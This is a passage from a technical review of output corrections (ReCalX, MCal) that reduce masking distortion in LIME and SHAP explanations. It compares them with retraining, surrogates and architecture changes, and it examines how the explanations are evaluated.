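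In the example of 100 masked scans, the correction added 1.25 to the "tumor" logit and did nothing else. It switched 75 predictions but would not change any attribution of a logit or margin, because it adds the same amount to the clean output as to the masked ones. For the same reason, a single offset could not repair the scores of 5, 3 and 2 in the earlier example. A constant offset can still change explanations of probabilities. If revealing one patch raises the probability of "tumor" from 10% to 30% before the correction, it raises it from 28% to 60% afterward, so the patch's effect grows from 20 percentage points to 32.

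Sridhar and colleagues used this simpler version when they tested LIME and SHAP on brain scans. Any change in the ranking of patches in their tests must come from the matrix or the softmax.

The matrix can reorder features even when the tool explains logits. Suppose masking tends to make dog photographs look like mazes. A high "maze" logit may then indicate that the clean prediction was "dog", so the fitted correction may add half the "maze" logit to the "dog" logit.

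| Patch | Score for "dog" | Score for "maze" | Score for corrected "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Body | 2 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Grass | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Revealing the body lowers the "maze" logit a great deal, which now counts against "dog", so the body drops below the grass.

These corrected scores aren't unique, though. Subtracting the "dog" row of $W$ from every row leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes the corrected "dog" logit constant, so every patch scores zero for "dog". An attribution of one corrected logit therefore partly reflects which of many equivalent matrices the optimiser returned. The margin between two classes depends on the difference between two rows of $W$, which this subtraction doesn't change.

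Using a separate corrector for each mask level produces all three effects at once. The offsets add a constant to every feature's score for a margin. The matrices mix the scores of different classes, and because they differ between levels, they also change how much weight each level has.

The weighted sum no longer holds once the tool explains probabilities. In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) keep linearity for any number of classes by explaining the whole distribution. Each feature's contribution is a list of positive numbers, one per class, that sum to 1. Contributions combine by multiplying the numbers for each class and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A contribution with equal numbers for all classes has no effect. They prove that only one such explanation has linearity, symmetry and efficiency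 in this arithmetic.

Output corrections fit this arithmetic well. A temperature raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, which is how Noé and colleagues define multiplication by a number. An offset multiplies each class's probability by a constant and rescales, which is their version of addition. The results for margins therefore also hold exactly for the whole distribution. An offset that depends only on the number of masked features changes every feature's contribution by the same factors, and a single offset for all mask levels cancels. A matrix also fits if all its rows have the same sum. However, a feature's contribution is no longer a single number, so ranking the features still requires choosing which classes to compare.

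## Comparison with changing the inputs, the weights or the architecture

Output corrections adjust the classifier's outputs after it has responded to whatever replaces the masked features. Other methods aim to prevent that response by filling the masked parts with realistic content, training the classifier on masked inputs, training a second network to predict from masked inputs, or using an architecture that can leave features out.

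### Realistic replacement

A generative model can fill a masked region with content that fits the rest of the input. Ideally, the tool would draw many fillings from the distribution of real inputs that share the visible features and average the classifier's outputs:

$$f_S(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\big]$$

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues show what can happen when the fillings ignore the visible features. They built artificial tables with 20 columns. In an ordinary row, every column is a noisy copy of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five columns follow the opposite value. They trained a detector that found every outlier, so a correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five columns highest.

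When the Shapley calculation filled masked columns with values from other rows chosen at random, it got this wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Filling them from the correct conditional distribution produced far fewer errors. Random filling often combines columns from a "0" row and a "1" row, and the mixture looks like an outlier even when both rows are ordinary.

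The conditional distribution is unknown for real data, so a generative model has to approximate it, and the explanation then depends partly on that model's output. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from text. They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and measured accuracy. The two best methods were blocking the model's attention to a word and replacing the word with a mask token. Averaging over plausible words from a generative model regularly gave accuracy more than ten points below the best method.

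They use accuracy as a proxy for how unfamiliar the altered text is to the model. This may make realistic replacements look more unfamiliar than they are, because a plausible word adds its own evidence about the label. If a generator fills the gap in "a truly ___ film" with "awful" when the original word was "moving", the classifier will misclassify the review even though the sentence is natural.

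This remedy needs only the classifier's outputs, but it multiplies the number of times the classifier must be run. With ten fillings per mask, a LIME explanation based on 5,000 masks takes 50,000 runs.

### Training on masked inputs

A classifier can learn how to treat masked inputs if they are part of its training data. Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of every example to each training batch, with the same label as the original. The copy keeps 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the ways of removing words almost disappeared. However, accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets.

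Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then explains a prediction by masking the word. The mask token never appeared in the training data for this task, so the output for it depends largely on the initial weights and the training settings. Two classifiers trained this way could agree on every real word and still give the same word different attributions. Hase and colleagues think people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, so they argue for training on masked inputs, which brings the explanation closer to that. In this simple case, an output correction would work just as well, because every masked input is the same and one adjustment fixes them all.

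For images, Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out. The retrained network changed its predictions much less under masking. In the test where four LIME rankings had tied on the original ResNet, the retrained network's own ranking did best.

Training took about 20 hours on four data-centre GPUs. It required 90 passes through ImageNet's training set, or about 115 million images, while ReCalX needs about 20,000. Fine-tuning an existing network on a small dataset takes much less computation. Jain and colleagues adapted the same architecture to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in about an hour and a half on one GPU.

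Researchers also retrain classifiers to evaluate explanations. *Rethinking explanation evaluation under the retraining scheme* (2026) still lists the shift caused by altered inputs as a major concern for evaluations without retraining. The drawback of retraining is that the explanation then describes a different classifier from the original.

### Surrogates that answer the masked queries

A surrogate leaves the original classifier alone. It is a second model $g$ that receives the masked input and learns to predict what the original would output for the complete one. Frye and colleagues proposed this as an alternative to their generative model. *FW-Shapley* (2025), a method for fast estimates of weighted Shapley values, trains its surrogate with the loss

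$$L(g)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_S\Big[D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\big)\Big]$$

The best possible surrogate $g$ outputs the conditional average from the section on realistic replacement. Suppose 100 photographs share the same visible patch, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for 60 of the complete photographs and 0.1 for the other 40. The surrogate receives the same masked input for all 100, so its loss is lowest when it outputs the average, $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=0.58$. It learns this average without a generative model, and the original classifier never has to process a masked input.

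MCal is a surrogate whose only input is the classifier's logits $z$ for the masked input. Up to a constant, its loss is the surrogate loss with $g(x_S)$ replaced by $\mathrm{softmax}(Wz+b)$ and $f(x)$ replaced by its top class. A full surrogate can use the visible features directly, so it can learn corrections that MCal can't, but it needs enough data to train a whole network.

The surrogate's input also has to show which features are missing. Frye and colleagues marked them with a value that doesn't occur in the data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) sets them to zero and adds one yes-or-no input per feature to record whether it is masked, and presents this as an improvement. The surrogate for a table with 20 columns then has 40 inputs, which distinguish a real zero from a missing value. Random forests and other standard models can also serve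 as the surrogate.

Recent work on Shapley values, including *InstaSHAP* (2025), still uses surrogates of this kind. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) uses "surrogate" differently, for a compact model fitted to a graph classifier's outputs on masked graphs. It then computes Shapley values from the compact model without querying the classifier again. This saves computing time, but the compact model would copy any distortion in the masked outputs. Fitting it to corrected outputs would avoid that.

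A conditional average depends on the data as well as the classifier. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) argues that this dependence is too strong and can make explanations misleading. Its alternative, ManifoldShap, evaluates the classifier only on inputs that resemble real data.

### Architectures that accept missing parts

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues can delete the tokens of masked patches before these layers. The remaining tokens keep their positions. When a mask doesn't line up with the patches, they delete every patch it touches, which removes slightly more of the image than intended.

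Deleting the tokens of masked patches requires no fill colour, so a LIME explanation can't depend on one. Retraining the transformer with half its patches dropped hardly changed how it behaved under masking, which suggests there was little distortion left to remove on ImageNet. Token deletion doesn't suit explanation tools that search for the best mask by gradually fading patches in and out, because a token can't be partly deleted.

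Language models can similarly ignore words through their attention masks. For convolutional networks, Balasubramanian and Feizi proposed layer masking, which applies the mask to the network's intermediate results as well as to the image. In their test, LIME scores matched the object outlines most closely with layer masking.

Some models for tabular data accept missing values directly. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, sends a row down a default branch wherever a tree splits on a column whose value is missing.

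### Access and cost

| Remedy | Access to the classifier | Preparation | Extra work per masked input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic replacement | outputs for filled-in inputs | a generative model of the data | several fillings, each with its own run |
| Training on masked inputs | weights, plus labelled training data | training or fine-tuning | none |
| Surrogate | outputs for clean inputs | training a second model | none, since the surrogate replaces the classifier |
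| Dropped patches, attention masks, layer masking | the code that runs the network | changes specific to the architecture | little or none |
| ReCalX | logits for masked inputs, plus a few hundred true labels | fitting one number per bin | negligible |
| MCal | logits for clean and masked inputs | fitting a matrix and offsets, in seconds | negligible |

Users who can reach a commercial model only through an online interface usually can't retrain it on masked inputs or change its architecture. Sridhar and colleagues give this as a main reason for MCal. A surrogate would also work in this setting and requires less access than MCal, because it uses only the model's outputs on unmasked inputs, but they didn't include one in their comparison.

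### MCal's comparison on eight medical datasets

Sridhar and colleagues compared MCal with the other remedies on images, text and tables. They used ViT-B16, a vision transformer, to classify brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and microscope images of breast tissue (BreakHis). Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, answered medical exam questions from two datasets, MedQA and MedMCQA. XGBoost classified tabular data on hospital patients (PhysioNet), breast tumours and fetal heart monitoring (CTG). By default, they replaced masked features with black patches in images, a placeholder word in text and the column mean in tables.

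The scores are missingness bias, averaged over mask levels, and lower is better.

| Dataset | Original | Replacement | Retraining | Architecture | Temperature | Vector scaling | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.00067 | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.202 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.186 | 0.166 | 0.0043 |
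| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.157 | 0.095 | 0.00094 |
| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.781 | 0.113 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.000019 |
| CTG | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.106 | 0.092 | 0.0034 |

MCal has the lowest bias on seven datasets, and retraining has the lowest on the brain scans. If two classes are equally common among the clean predictions, a bias of 0.118 means that masked predictions split about 74 to 26. MCal's 0.0074 corresponds to 56 to 44, and retraining's 0.00067 to 52 to 48.

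#### Retraining

Retraining removed at least 84% of the bias on all six image and table datasets. It failed only on text, where the bias rose slightly on MedQA and fell by a fifth on MedMCQA. Hase and colleagues had made smaller language models much more robust by training them on masked text, so the failure is probably due more to how Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama than to the approach.

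The comparison also gives MCal an advantage. Its scores come from the version with a separate corrector for each mask level, while the retrained classifier is a single model. Sridhar and colleagues trained that model with the same 50% masking as MCal's single corrector. Like that corrector, it rarely encountered very light or very heavy masks in training, though these also count towards its score. A classifier trained evenly on all mask levels would have been a fairer comparison. Hase and colleagues' training method comes closer to this, since it includes inputs with 95% of the words removed.

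In the appendix, Sridhar and colleagues suggest that the separate correctors may explain MCal's lead, and write that a single corrector typically does worse than retraining. They tried longer training on the tabular data, with 25,000 steps and 50 masked copies of each row, and neither approach was consistently better. The results support MCal as a substitute for retraining that takes less compute, but they don't show that correcting the outputs is better than correcting the weights.

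The measure may favour MCal a little more, because MCal's offsets match the clean class frequencies on average at each mask level, which is close to what the measure scores highly. The retrained model, by contrast, has to balance all levels at once.

#### Changes to the architecture

Attention masks barely helped the vision transformer, and on the brain scans the bias increased. This is surprising because Jain and colleagues had success with dropping patches on ImageNet. The most likely cause is that a network fine-tuned on complete medical images hasn't learned to interpret incomplete ones. Black pixels can't be responsible, because the network ignores the masked patches. Lost information isn't a good explanation either, because the retrained transformer also received only part of each scan and showed almost no bias. If fine-tuning on complete images is the cause, some of the bias that MCal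 removes comes from the incompleteness of the input and would occur whatever replaced the missing patches.

The mixed results for XGBoost fit this explanation. Its built-in handling of missing values reduced the bias on PhysioNet but doubled it on Breast Cancer and almost tripled it on CTG. PhysioNet contains hospital records, which usually have gaps, and XGBoost can learn sensible default branches from those gaps. The other two datasets are complete, so the default branches of models trained on them are probably arbitrary.

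#### Temperature and vector scaling

Temperature scaling can't change this score, so the temperature column should be identical to the original one. It is identical on the three tables and differs by at most 3% on the images and MedQA, a difference that could easily come from drawing new random masks.

MedMCQA is the exception, with a jump from 0.189 to 0.781. A negative fitted temperature would reverse the order of the answers and could produce this jump, as could a misprint. Sridhar and colleagues don't comment on it, and the same figure appears in both their September 2025 submission and their March 2026 revision. Under either explanation, the jump isn't evidence that temperature scaling increases missingness bias.

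Vector scaling is a more informative comparison because it can change the top class. It increased the bias on four datasets and reduced it on the other four. Sridhar and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues, who fitted vector scaling to true labels on clean inputs. If Sridhar and colleagues did the same, their version differs from MCal in the shape of the matrix, the fitting data and the target. Fitting vector scaling to masked inputs and clean predictions would show how much MCal's full matrix adds.

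#### Replacement

The replacement column covers only simple methods: the mean colour for images, deletion for words and the column mean for tables. It does not cover generative models that fill in realistic content.

For the tabular datasets, Sridhar and colleagues describe both the original stand-in and the replacement as the column mean, so the two should give the same bias. They nearly do on PhysioNet, but the replacement's bias is 41% higher on Breast Cancer and 34% lower on CTG. The two implementations may differ in some detail that the paper omits, such as which rows they average. The differences could also come from random variation between runs, and the table has no margins of error to rule this out.

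If variation of that size is normal, MCal and retraining are effectively tied on PhysioNet, at 0.0050 and 0.0056. MCal's score of 0.000019 on Breast Cancer also looks less impressive when expressed as a shift in class frequencies of about 0.3 percentage points, or fewer than two of the dataset's 569 cases.

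## Whether the corrected explanations are better

ReCalX lowers the calibration error on masked inputs, and MCal lowers missingness bias. Neither result shows that the attributions improve, and testing that directly is difficult because nobody knows the correct attribution for a real classifier. Decker et al. and Sridhar et al. therefore used indirect tests. If a test uses the corrected classifier to score the attributions, the correction can change the score even when the ranking of the features stays the same.

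| Test | Correction | Data | Role of the corrected classifier in the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain | ReCalX | tables | none |
| Human attention and object location | ReCalX | ImageNet | none |
| Stability | ReCalX | ImageNet | indirect, because the correction can shrink all the attributions |
| Sufficiency and comprehensiveness | MCal | brain scans | supplies every number in the score |

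### Remove and retrain

In a remove-and-retrain test, researchers delete the features that an explanation ranks highest, train a new classifier on the rest and measure how much the loss increases. A larger increase is evidence that the explanation is better.

Decker and colleagues ran this test on four tabular datasets with two kinds of network. They computed Shapley values using column means in place of masked values, averaged them over 1,000 rows to get one ranking per dataset, and retrained with three random seeds. On the Electricity dataset, deleting the top three columns raised the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the uncorrected one. The order within the top three doesn't affect a retrained network, so the two sets of three must have differed by at least one column. Wherever the rankings differed, deleting columns by the ReCalX ranking raised the loss more. Results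 were similar on six further datasets and with rankings based on LIME.

The results from the retrained networks are the best evidence for ReCalX, because those networks never use the correction. ReCalX does use true labels, but its temperatures contain no information about individual columns.

However, the test measures how useful the deleted columns are for predicting the label, which can differ from how much the original classifier relied on them. Suppose two columns are identical and the classifier uses only the first. A correct explanation ranks the first column at the top, but deleting it does no harm because the retrained network uses the copy. A wrong explanation would score better if it put a weaker column that has no copy at the top. *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025) likewise warns that, after retraining, the test may no longer concern the original model.

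*Rethinking explanation evaluation under the retraining scheme* identifies another problem that arises when the deleted features differ between inputs. Water may be the main evidence for "boat" and weaker evidence for "heron". In a heron photograph, water then counts against "heron" overall because it is stronger evidence for "boat". Deleting the highest-ranked patches removes the water from the boat photographs but leaves it in the heron photographs. The retrained network can then recognise herons by the water, so its accuracy stays high and the explanation looks poor. With 90% of the features deleted, all three explanation methods in that paper's small image tests did worse than random deletion. ReCalX's test avoids this problem because it deletes the same columns from every row, but duplicate columns can still be a problem.

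The same paper proposes keeping the top-ranked features instead, masking the rest and retraining only the classifier's last layer. Leaving the earlier layers unchanged keeps the test closer to the original model. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, it ran 100 times faster than full retraining. The main evidence for the test is that it ranked three gradient-based methods in the order that theory predicts, which is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer. It would still be a useful check on ReCalX's image explanations, for which Decker and colleagues report no retraining results.

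### Stability

A stability test changes an input very slightly and measures how far the attribution moves. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of explanations for models that read documents, defines maximum sensitivity as

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\ \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the attribution for input $x$ and $r$ is the largest change allowed. In practice, researchers try a number of random changes and take the largest result. Average sensitivity takes the mean instead. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends considering the maximum as well, since an explanation that is stable on average may still change drastically in the worst case.

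Decker and colleagues took both measures on 200 ImageNet photographs, with four classifiers, three explanation tools and two stand-ins. ReCalX lowered both in all 24 combinations. The table gives maximum sensitivity before and after the correction, with black pixels as the stand-in.

| Classifier | LIME | KernelSHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.914 → 1.595 | 2.873 → 2.143 | 1.247 → 1.025 |
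| DenseNet121 | 1.649 → 1.101 | 2.649 → 1.535 | 0.777 → 0.776 |
| ViT | 2.339 → 1.571 | 2.309 → 2.028 | 1.467 → 1.126 |
| SigLIP | 1.737 → 1.093 | 2.729 → 1.787 | 1.606 → 1.033 |

The largest improvement was 42%, for DenseNet121 with KernelSHAP. Average sensitivity improved less, and with blurring, KernelSHAP's average fell by only 3% to 5%. The improvements also don't match the gains in calibration very closely. With black pixels, ResNet50 had the largest calibration error of the four models, and ReCalX removed almost all of it, but KernelSHAP's average sensitivity fell by 5%, compared with 23% for DenseNet121.

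Some of the occlusion scores look doubtful. For ResNet50 and SigLIP, the uncorrected scores on both measures are identical to three decimals whether the masked regions are blacked out or blurred. Two such different ways of masking should almost never produce identical scores, so a copying error or a reused run seems likely.

#### The size of the attributions

The formula above doesn't divide by the size of the attribution, which could make ReCalX look better than it is. With two classes and a high temperature, doubling the temperature roughly halves every score in an explanation of probabilities. This also halves the sensitivity, even though the relative sizes of the scores stay the same. At an infinite temperature, every score would be zero, so the explanation would be perfectly stable but wouldn't show which features matter.

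A relative version of the measure divides the change by the size of the original attribution, which removes this effect. Decker and colleagues don't say in the main text which version they used, but it may have been the relative one. On that version, two unrelated attributions of the same size would score $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, and with black pixels, KernelSHAP's uncorrected average sensitivity is between 1.40 and 1.47 for all four classifiers.

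If they used the relative version, the uncorrected KernelSHAP explanations had almost nothing in common before and after a tiny change to the photograph. The corrected averages, from 1.13 to 1.36, would correspond to cosine similarities of very roughly 0.4 to 0.1, so even the corrected explanations would be unstable. Some of this instability could be sampling noise, because KernelSHAP usually draws new random masks for each explanation. Running the tool twice on the same photograph would show how much. If they used the unscaled version, we can't tell from the figures whether the explanations became more stable or the attributions just became smaller.

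Rank correlation would avoid the problem because it depends only on the order of the features. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (2026) includes rank correlation among its measures and counts only pairs of images for which the model's prediction stays the same. That restriction would matter for a test of MCal, which can change predictions.

Even a perfect measure of stability would not establish whether an explanation is right, because a tool that returned the same heatmap for every photograph would be completely stable. Researchers are also still working out how far to trust the stability measures. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) proposed two tests for checking two of them, average sensitivity and maximum sensitivity.

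### Human attention and object location

In the workshop version of their work, Decker and colleagues compared explanations with human annotations in two tests, each using 200 ImageNet photographs. The first computes the rank correlation between the attribution and a map of the regions people consider important for recognising the object. The second computes the share of positive attribution that falls inside a box drawn around the object.

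| Classifier and tool | Correlation with human attention | Share inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, Shapley values | 0.164 → 0.240 | 0.3619 → 0.3816 |
| DenseNet, LIME | 0.193 → 0.210 | 0.3328 → 0.3415 |
| ViT, Shapley values | 0.126 → 0.172 | 0.3345 → 0.3485 |
| ViT, LIME | 0.157 → 0.168 | 0.3125 → 0.3156 |
| SigLIP, Shapley values | 0.196 → 0.221 | 0.4548 → 0.4788 |
| SigLIP, LIME | 0.204 → 0.211 | 0.4125 → 0.4174 |

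All twelve results improved. Agreement with human attention rose substantially for Shapley values, by up to 46% for the DenseNet, but only slightly for LIME. Location scores rose by at most 2.4 percentage points. A uniform heatmap's location score would equal the fraction of the photograph inside the box, and without that figure it's hard to judge how good a score of 0.36 is.

The location score can also improve when the ranking stays the same, because it ignores negative attributions. In the toy dog photograph, the Shapley values were 0.53 for the head, 0.23 for the body and 0.03 for the grass. A box containing the head and the body would hold 96% of the positive attribution. Correcting the output for the black picture lowered each value by about 0.13, which made the grass's value negative. The box would then hold 100%, although the order of the three patches is unchanged.

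Rank correlation can't rise in this way, so the human-attention result is stronger evidence that the rankings changed. ReCalX also has no information about where the object is, so any shift in the explanations towards the object must come from the classifier's own outputs.

That still doesn't show that the classifier relied on those regions. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a correct explanation highlights the water and scores badly on both tests. The correlation could also have risen because the attributions became less noisy. Random errors in an attribution usually weaken its correlation with any other map, so reducing them would probably improve its agreement with human attention wherever the two already overlapped.

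### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness on brain scans

Sridhar and colleagues tested whether MCal's single corrector improves LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans. They scored the explanations with two measures that look at the probability of the clean prediction:

- **Sufficiency** is the drop in this probability when the classifier receives only the $k$ top-ranked features. A small drop means that those features are enough to support the prediction.
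- **Comprehensiveness**, which they call sensitivity, is the drop when the $k$ top-ranked features are masked and the rest are visible. A large drop means that the prediction depended on those features.

They report that both fell after the correction, showing the results as graphs without giving figures in the text.

The fall in comprehensiveness would normally count against the explanations, because higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are usually taken to indicate a more faithful explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also follows this convention. Sridhar and colleagues instead read the lower comprehensiveness as a sign that the corrected model is more robust to masking. This reading is reasonable, but it concerns the model and does not support the explanation.

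#### How both scores can fall without a better ranking

Both measures use the corrected classifier's outputs on masked inputs. Fitting MCal raises the probability of the clean prediction on these inputs, and both measures subtract that probability, so they come close to measuring how well the fitting worked.

Suppose a scan has two patches, one showing a tumor and one showing healthy tissue. The correction multiplies the odds of "tumor" by 9 for every input, which adds about 2.2 to its logit.

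| Visible patches | Probability of "tumor" before | Probability of "tumor" after |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| tumour patch only | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| healthy patch only | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| neither | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The Shapley values are 0.55 for the tumour patch and 0.25 for the healthy one before the correction, and 0.35 and 0.14 after it. The tumour patch ranks first both times. With $k=1$, the two measures give:

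| Top-ranked patch | Sufficiency before | Sufficiency after | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tumour (correct) | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| healthy (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall for the correct ranking, as Sridhar and colleagues found, but they also fall for the wrong one. The wrong ranking on the corrected classifier has a better sufficiency (0.30) than the correct ranking on the original classifier (0.40). If the measures used the difference between the two logits instead of the probability, neither score would change, because this correction adds the same amount for every input.

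The problem isn't limited to MCal. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, argue that researchers can't use these measures to compare explanations of different models, and a corrected classifier counts as a different model. They give two linear models whose correct attributions are known exactly. Both models output 1 on an input of four ones, and the correct attributions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 for the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for the second. Averaged over all values of $k$, the first model's perfect explanation gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.50, while the second's, also perfect, gets 0.90 and 0.35. The second scores better on both measures only because its model relies mainly on one feature.

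To fix this, they find the best and worst scores that any ordering of the features could get on the same model and input, and report where the explanation's score falls between them. In the brain-scan example, the correct ranking has the best possible score both before and after the correction, so the normalised score would show no improvement. Trying every ordering takes too long for more than about a dozen features, but an approximate search can handle longer inputs.

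A simpler check would be to produce a ranking with each classifier, original and corrected, and score both rankings on both classifiers. If the corrected ranking did better on both, the ranking itself would have improved. If it did worse on the original classifier, the result would be harder to interpret, because that classifier's responses to masked inputs are the ones in doubt.

### Selected examples

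Sridhar and colleagues also show individual explanations, including one for a medical exam question that GPT-4o-mini answered with four drugs as the options. LIME scored the words of the question. After the correction, it gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and "pain", and less to "suprapubic", which describes a location in the lower abdomen. Hematuria is a typical sign of poisoning by cyclophosphamide, one of the four options. Sridhar and colleagues think the new explanation may be closer to clinical reasoning, but say that medical experts need to check it and that its faithfulness needs further testing. A doctor's approval would not show whether GPT-4o-mini relied on those words.

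In selected brain scans, LIME gave less weight to patches near the border after the correction. This seems like an improvement because tumours are rarely there, and researchers could check some of these patches without new annotations. The border of a brain scan is often already black, so replacing a patch there with black leaves the image unchanged. Masking such a patch can't change the original classifier's output, so the patch's exact Shapley value and occlusion score are zero, and any weight KernelSHAP gives it is an error. Researchers could measure this error before and after the correction.

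The same check could also measure how much weight a correction that depends on the mask level gives to features that the classifier ignores.

Decker and colleagues also show four photographs in which the corrected explanation is less noisy and more concentrated on the object. They chose them because the corrected and uncorrected explanations differed a lot, so the photographs illustrate what ReCalX can do but provide little evidence about a typical case.

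### Independent evidence and newer models

Both methods passed peer review. Decker and colleagues published ReCalX at NeurIPS 2025, and Sridhar and colleagues published MCal at ICLR 2026. But all the results above come from the teams that developed the corrections. Neither team compared explanations from ReCalX with those from MCal, so there is no direct evidence about which produces better attributions.

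Sridhar and colleagues measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness only on the vision transformer for brain scans. For language models, the evidence on explanation quality consists of selected examples. The newest language models in either paper, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024.

Tests on masked inputs are still common for newer models. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains answers from two models that process images and text, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA. Its method searches for the image regions that best preserve the probability of the answer when a baseline image replaces everything else. The explanations are then evaluated by adding and removing regions and tracking the model's response. Because the search and the evaluation use closely related scores, a set of regions could do well on both partly because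 of how the model reacts to the baseline image. Correcting the outputs first wouldn't make the evaluation independent of the search, because both would use the corrected outputs.

### A test with planted features

A fairer test would use classifiers whose reliance on particular features is known in advance. One way to run it would be:

1. Build a dataset in which a planted feature determines the label. For example, a small symbol in one of two shapes could appear at a random position in each scan, with everything else unrelated to the label.
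2. Train an ordinary classifier on complete images, without masking, so that it can develop the usual distortions.
3. Check that it uses the symbol. Exchanging the symbols of two scans should exchange the predictions, and exchanging any other region should change nothing. All the edited scans are complete and resemble the training data, so this check needs no stand-in.
4. Fit ReCalX and MCal in the usual way, and measure how much masking distorts the outputs before and after. If there was little distortion to begin with, the test can't show whether removing it helps.
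5. Explain the same scans with the original and corrected classifiers, using identical random masks.
6. Compare how often the symbol ranks first and how much weight goes to irrelevant patches. Neither score requires another run of a classifier on masked inputs.

Some of the classifiers should rely on a feature that people would consider wrong. Suppose the training scans contain real tumours, but a hospital's tag in the corner predicts the label perfectly, and step 3 confirms that the classifier uses only the tag. If a correction lowers the tag's share of attribution from 50% to 30% and raises the tumour's from 20% to 50%, the explanation becomes closer to a doctor's view but less accurate. The planted-feature test would detect this error, whereas a test based on human attention would score it as an improvement.

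Other classifiers could rely on two planted features with known effects of different sizes. This would test whether a correction recovers the relative sizes of the effects, not just their order. A useful control would assign the same temperatures to the wrong mask levels. If the control improved the explanations as much as ReCalX did, the benefit would come from something other than matching confidence to the amount of masking, such as a general flattening of the outputs.

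Planted features are simpler than the evidence in real scans, so good results on them might not fully carry over. Sridhar and colleagues cite existing benchmarks that could make the test more realistic, including a synthetic set of bird images for analysing explanations part by part. They leave a broader evaluation of explanations to future work.

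## What a correction of the outputs cannot recover

ReCalX and MCal correct the classifier's output for a masked input using only that output and, in most versions, the mask level. Two masked inputs with the same logits and mask level therefore get the same corrected output, even when their clean predictions differ. Replacing the temperature or matrix with a neural network wouldn't help, because any function of the logits and mask level has the same limit.

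Information theory calls this the data processing inequality. Let $C$ be the clean prediction, $X'$ the masked input, $z$ its logits and $R(z)$ the corrected output. At a fixed mask level,

$$I(R(z),C)\;\le\;I(z,C)\;\le\;I(X',C)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The classifier computes $z$ from $X'$ alone, and the correction computes $R(z)$ from $z$ alone. Each step can lose information about $C$ but can't add any.

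A correction loses no information if it is reversible. Decker and colleagues require something similar: the corrected output must contain as much information about the true label as the original. They prove that strictly increasing functions meet this requirement. ReCalX therefore keeps all the information in the masked output, but it can't restore what the classifier has already discarded.

### The best achievable accuracy

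In an invented example, a classifier is applied to 100 photographs, each half masked. It gives "dog" a probability of 60% for 60 of them and 20% for the other 40.

| Masked output for "dog" | Ears | Photographs | Clean prediction "dog" | Clean prediction "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | pointed | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 60% | floppy | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 20% | pointed | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| 20% | floppy | 10 | 8 | 2 |

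The ears are visible in every photograph, but a correction receives only the first column. Its best choice is "dog" whenever the output is 60%, which matches 40 of 60 clean predictions, and "cat" whenever it is 20%, which matches 30 of 40. No correction can match more than 70 out of 100. In general, the limit is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_c P(C=c\mid z)\big]$$

The original classifier already reaches 70 here, so a correction can only improve the confidence, from 60% to 67% and from 20% to 25%.

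A model that also used the ears, the half that the mask leaves visible, could match 88 of the clean predictions, 18 more than the classifier's output alone allows. The remaining 12 depend on what the mask hides. Determining the clean prediction takes 0.69 of mutual information, of which the output provides 0.09 and the output and ears together provide 0.34. Retraining the classifier or using a surrogate could recover some of the 18.

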